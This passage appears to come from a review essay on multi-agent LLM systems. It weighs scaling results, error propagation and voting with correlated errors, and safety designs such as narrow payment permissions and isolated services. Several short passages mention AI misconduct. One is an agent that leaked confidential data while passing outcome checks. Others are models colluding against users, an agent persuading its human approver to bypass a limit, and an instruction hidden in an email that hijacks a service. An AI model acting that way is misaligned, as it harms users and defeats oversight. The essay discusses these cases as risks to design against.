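Kim and Liu (2026), summarising an earlier version in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, emphasised dramatic gains on tasks that agents can do in parallel. In the revised results, only financial analysis shows a gain of that size. The differences in software repair are too small to mean much. Each of eight models attempted 20 repairs with each design, so the single agent's lead over the centralised team is only two or three repairs out of 160.

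Kim and colleagues also estimate, as a general rule, that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. However, decentralised teams beat the single agent on office tasks, where it was already well above that level. Their statistical model picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in actual scores. A simpler model that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

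### How errors spread

The most quotable result is that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones, with hybrid teams at 5.1 and decentralised teams at 7.8. These figures do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues estimated from the records how much extra work coordination failures had caused. On average, independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates was only

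(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18

The larger factors also had no significant relationship with success once the researchers accounted for other differences, such as efficiency.

The order of the teams is still informative. Agents in an independent team cannot mislead one another because they never see each other's work, but nobody compares their answers, so any mistake can reach the final report. The centralised teams had a checker and the lowest error factor of the four. Dividing the work creates opportunities for checks, as Drexler argued, but they help only if someone does the checking.

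### Later comparisons

Later work has not settled when teams of agents are worth using. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 100 prediction-market questions under five forms of coordination. They kept the model, tools and instructions the same and switched off web search, but let total computation vary. Two designs gave the best combinations of accuracy and cost, but no two designs differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work for a company and present the study as a first trial of their method.

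They also describe a problem that Ao and colleagues raised in 2026. If a team can read more documents or use more tools than a single agent, its better result may come from the extra information and not from dividing the work. This could apply to the financial tasks, where several agents could search more widely than one. Which explanation is right matters a lot for the dispute over decomposition, though not for a company that only wants a better report.

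Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, conclude from three earlier studies that the simpler design generally performs better at equal cost. They did not test this themselves, and financial analysis may be an exception. A single agent also avoids the work of coordination, so it is a sensible default for a task with many dependent steps.

### Performance is not safety

These experiments mostly measure correct answers and completed tasks, so they would miss misconduct like that in the negotiation described earlier, where the vendor's agent disclosed confidential information but passed every check on the outcome. A team with a lower score might have prevented such a leak, or might have spread the information among more agents.

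The teams also differed from the systems Drexler has in mind. Each combination in the main comparison by Kim and colleagues used a single model, and the researchers varied how the agents communicated, not what they were allowed to do. The results are useful evidence about coordination overhead, but they provide little evidence about whether separate permissions or independent reviewers make AI systems safer.

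### One capable agent with narrow permissions

A developer can divide authority between components while leaving the reasoning to one agent. Suppose a company uses one capable agent to handle its bills. The agent reads the invoices, contracts and emails together, so it can detect that an invoice charges for goods the company returned. It cannot send money itself, so it submits a request to an ordinary payment program, which pays only approved suppliers, refuses any amount above a limit and refers new bank details to a person.

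This design keeps most of the context that Ngo wanted to preserve and puts the strictest interface where a mistake would do the most harm. It need not hurt performance much, since the contracts that Xiao and colleagues tested hardly reduced the share of permitted tasks an agent completed. However, the payment program cannot detect that the agent has chosen the wrong approved supplier, and broader permissions would weaken the protection. The design also addresses only part of Ngo's worry about powerful services, because an agent that can persuade the person who approves its requests may get around the limit.

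### Services that share a model

Another option is to build several services on the same model and give each a different role. This is cheap, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents that share a model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the services are poor checks on each other. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) for each role may not make the services different enough, since a legal service and a medical service could both inherit errors from the original model.

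Voting shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose three services each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. Now suppose that 6% of tasks mislead all three because they share a model, and that their other errors are independent. Each service is then wrong on 4/94, or about 4.3%, of the remaining tasks, and the majority is wrong in about 6.5% of all cases. Adding more copies could never bring this below 6%.

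Drexler worries about deliberate cooperation as well as shared mistakes. He lists similar histories and goals, free communication and a small number of systems among the conditions that help AI systems collude against the people using them. To prevent this, he recommends diverse systems with restricted communication and little knowledge of each other's circumstances. Copies of one model that can message each other freely meet several of these conditions for collusion. His argument draws on elementary game theory, not experiments, so it supports these precautions better than it supports his stronger claim that developers can readily prevent collusion.

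A boundary between services can still be useful when they share a model. Suppose one service reads emails from strangers but cannot make payments, and another makes payments but never receives the emails. Both run on the same model, and either could follow an instruction hidden in an email. But if the first can send the second only an invoice number, the instruction cannot get through, and the payment service can look up the amount in the company's own records. The attacker could still make the first service send the number of the wrong invoice.
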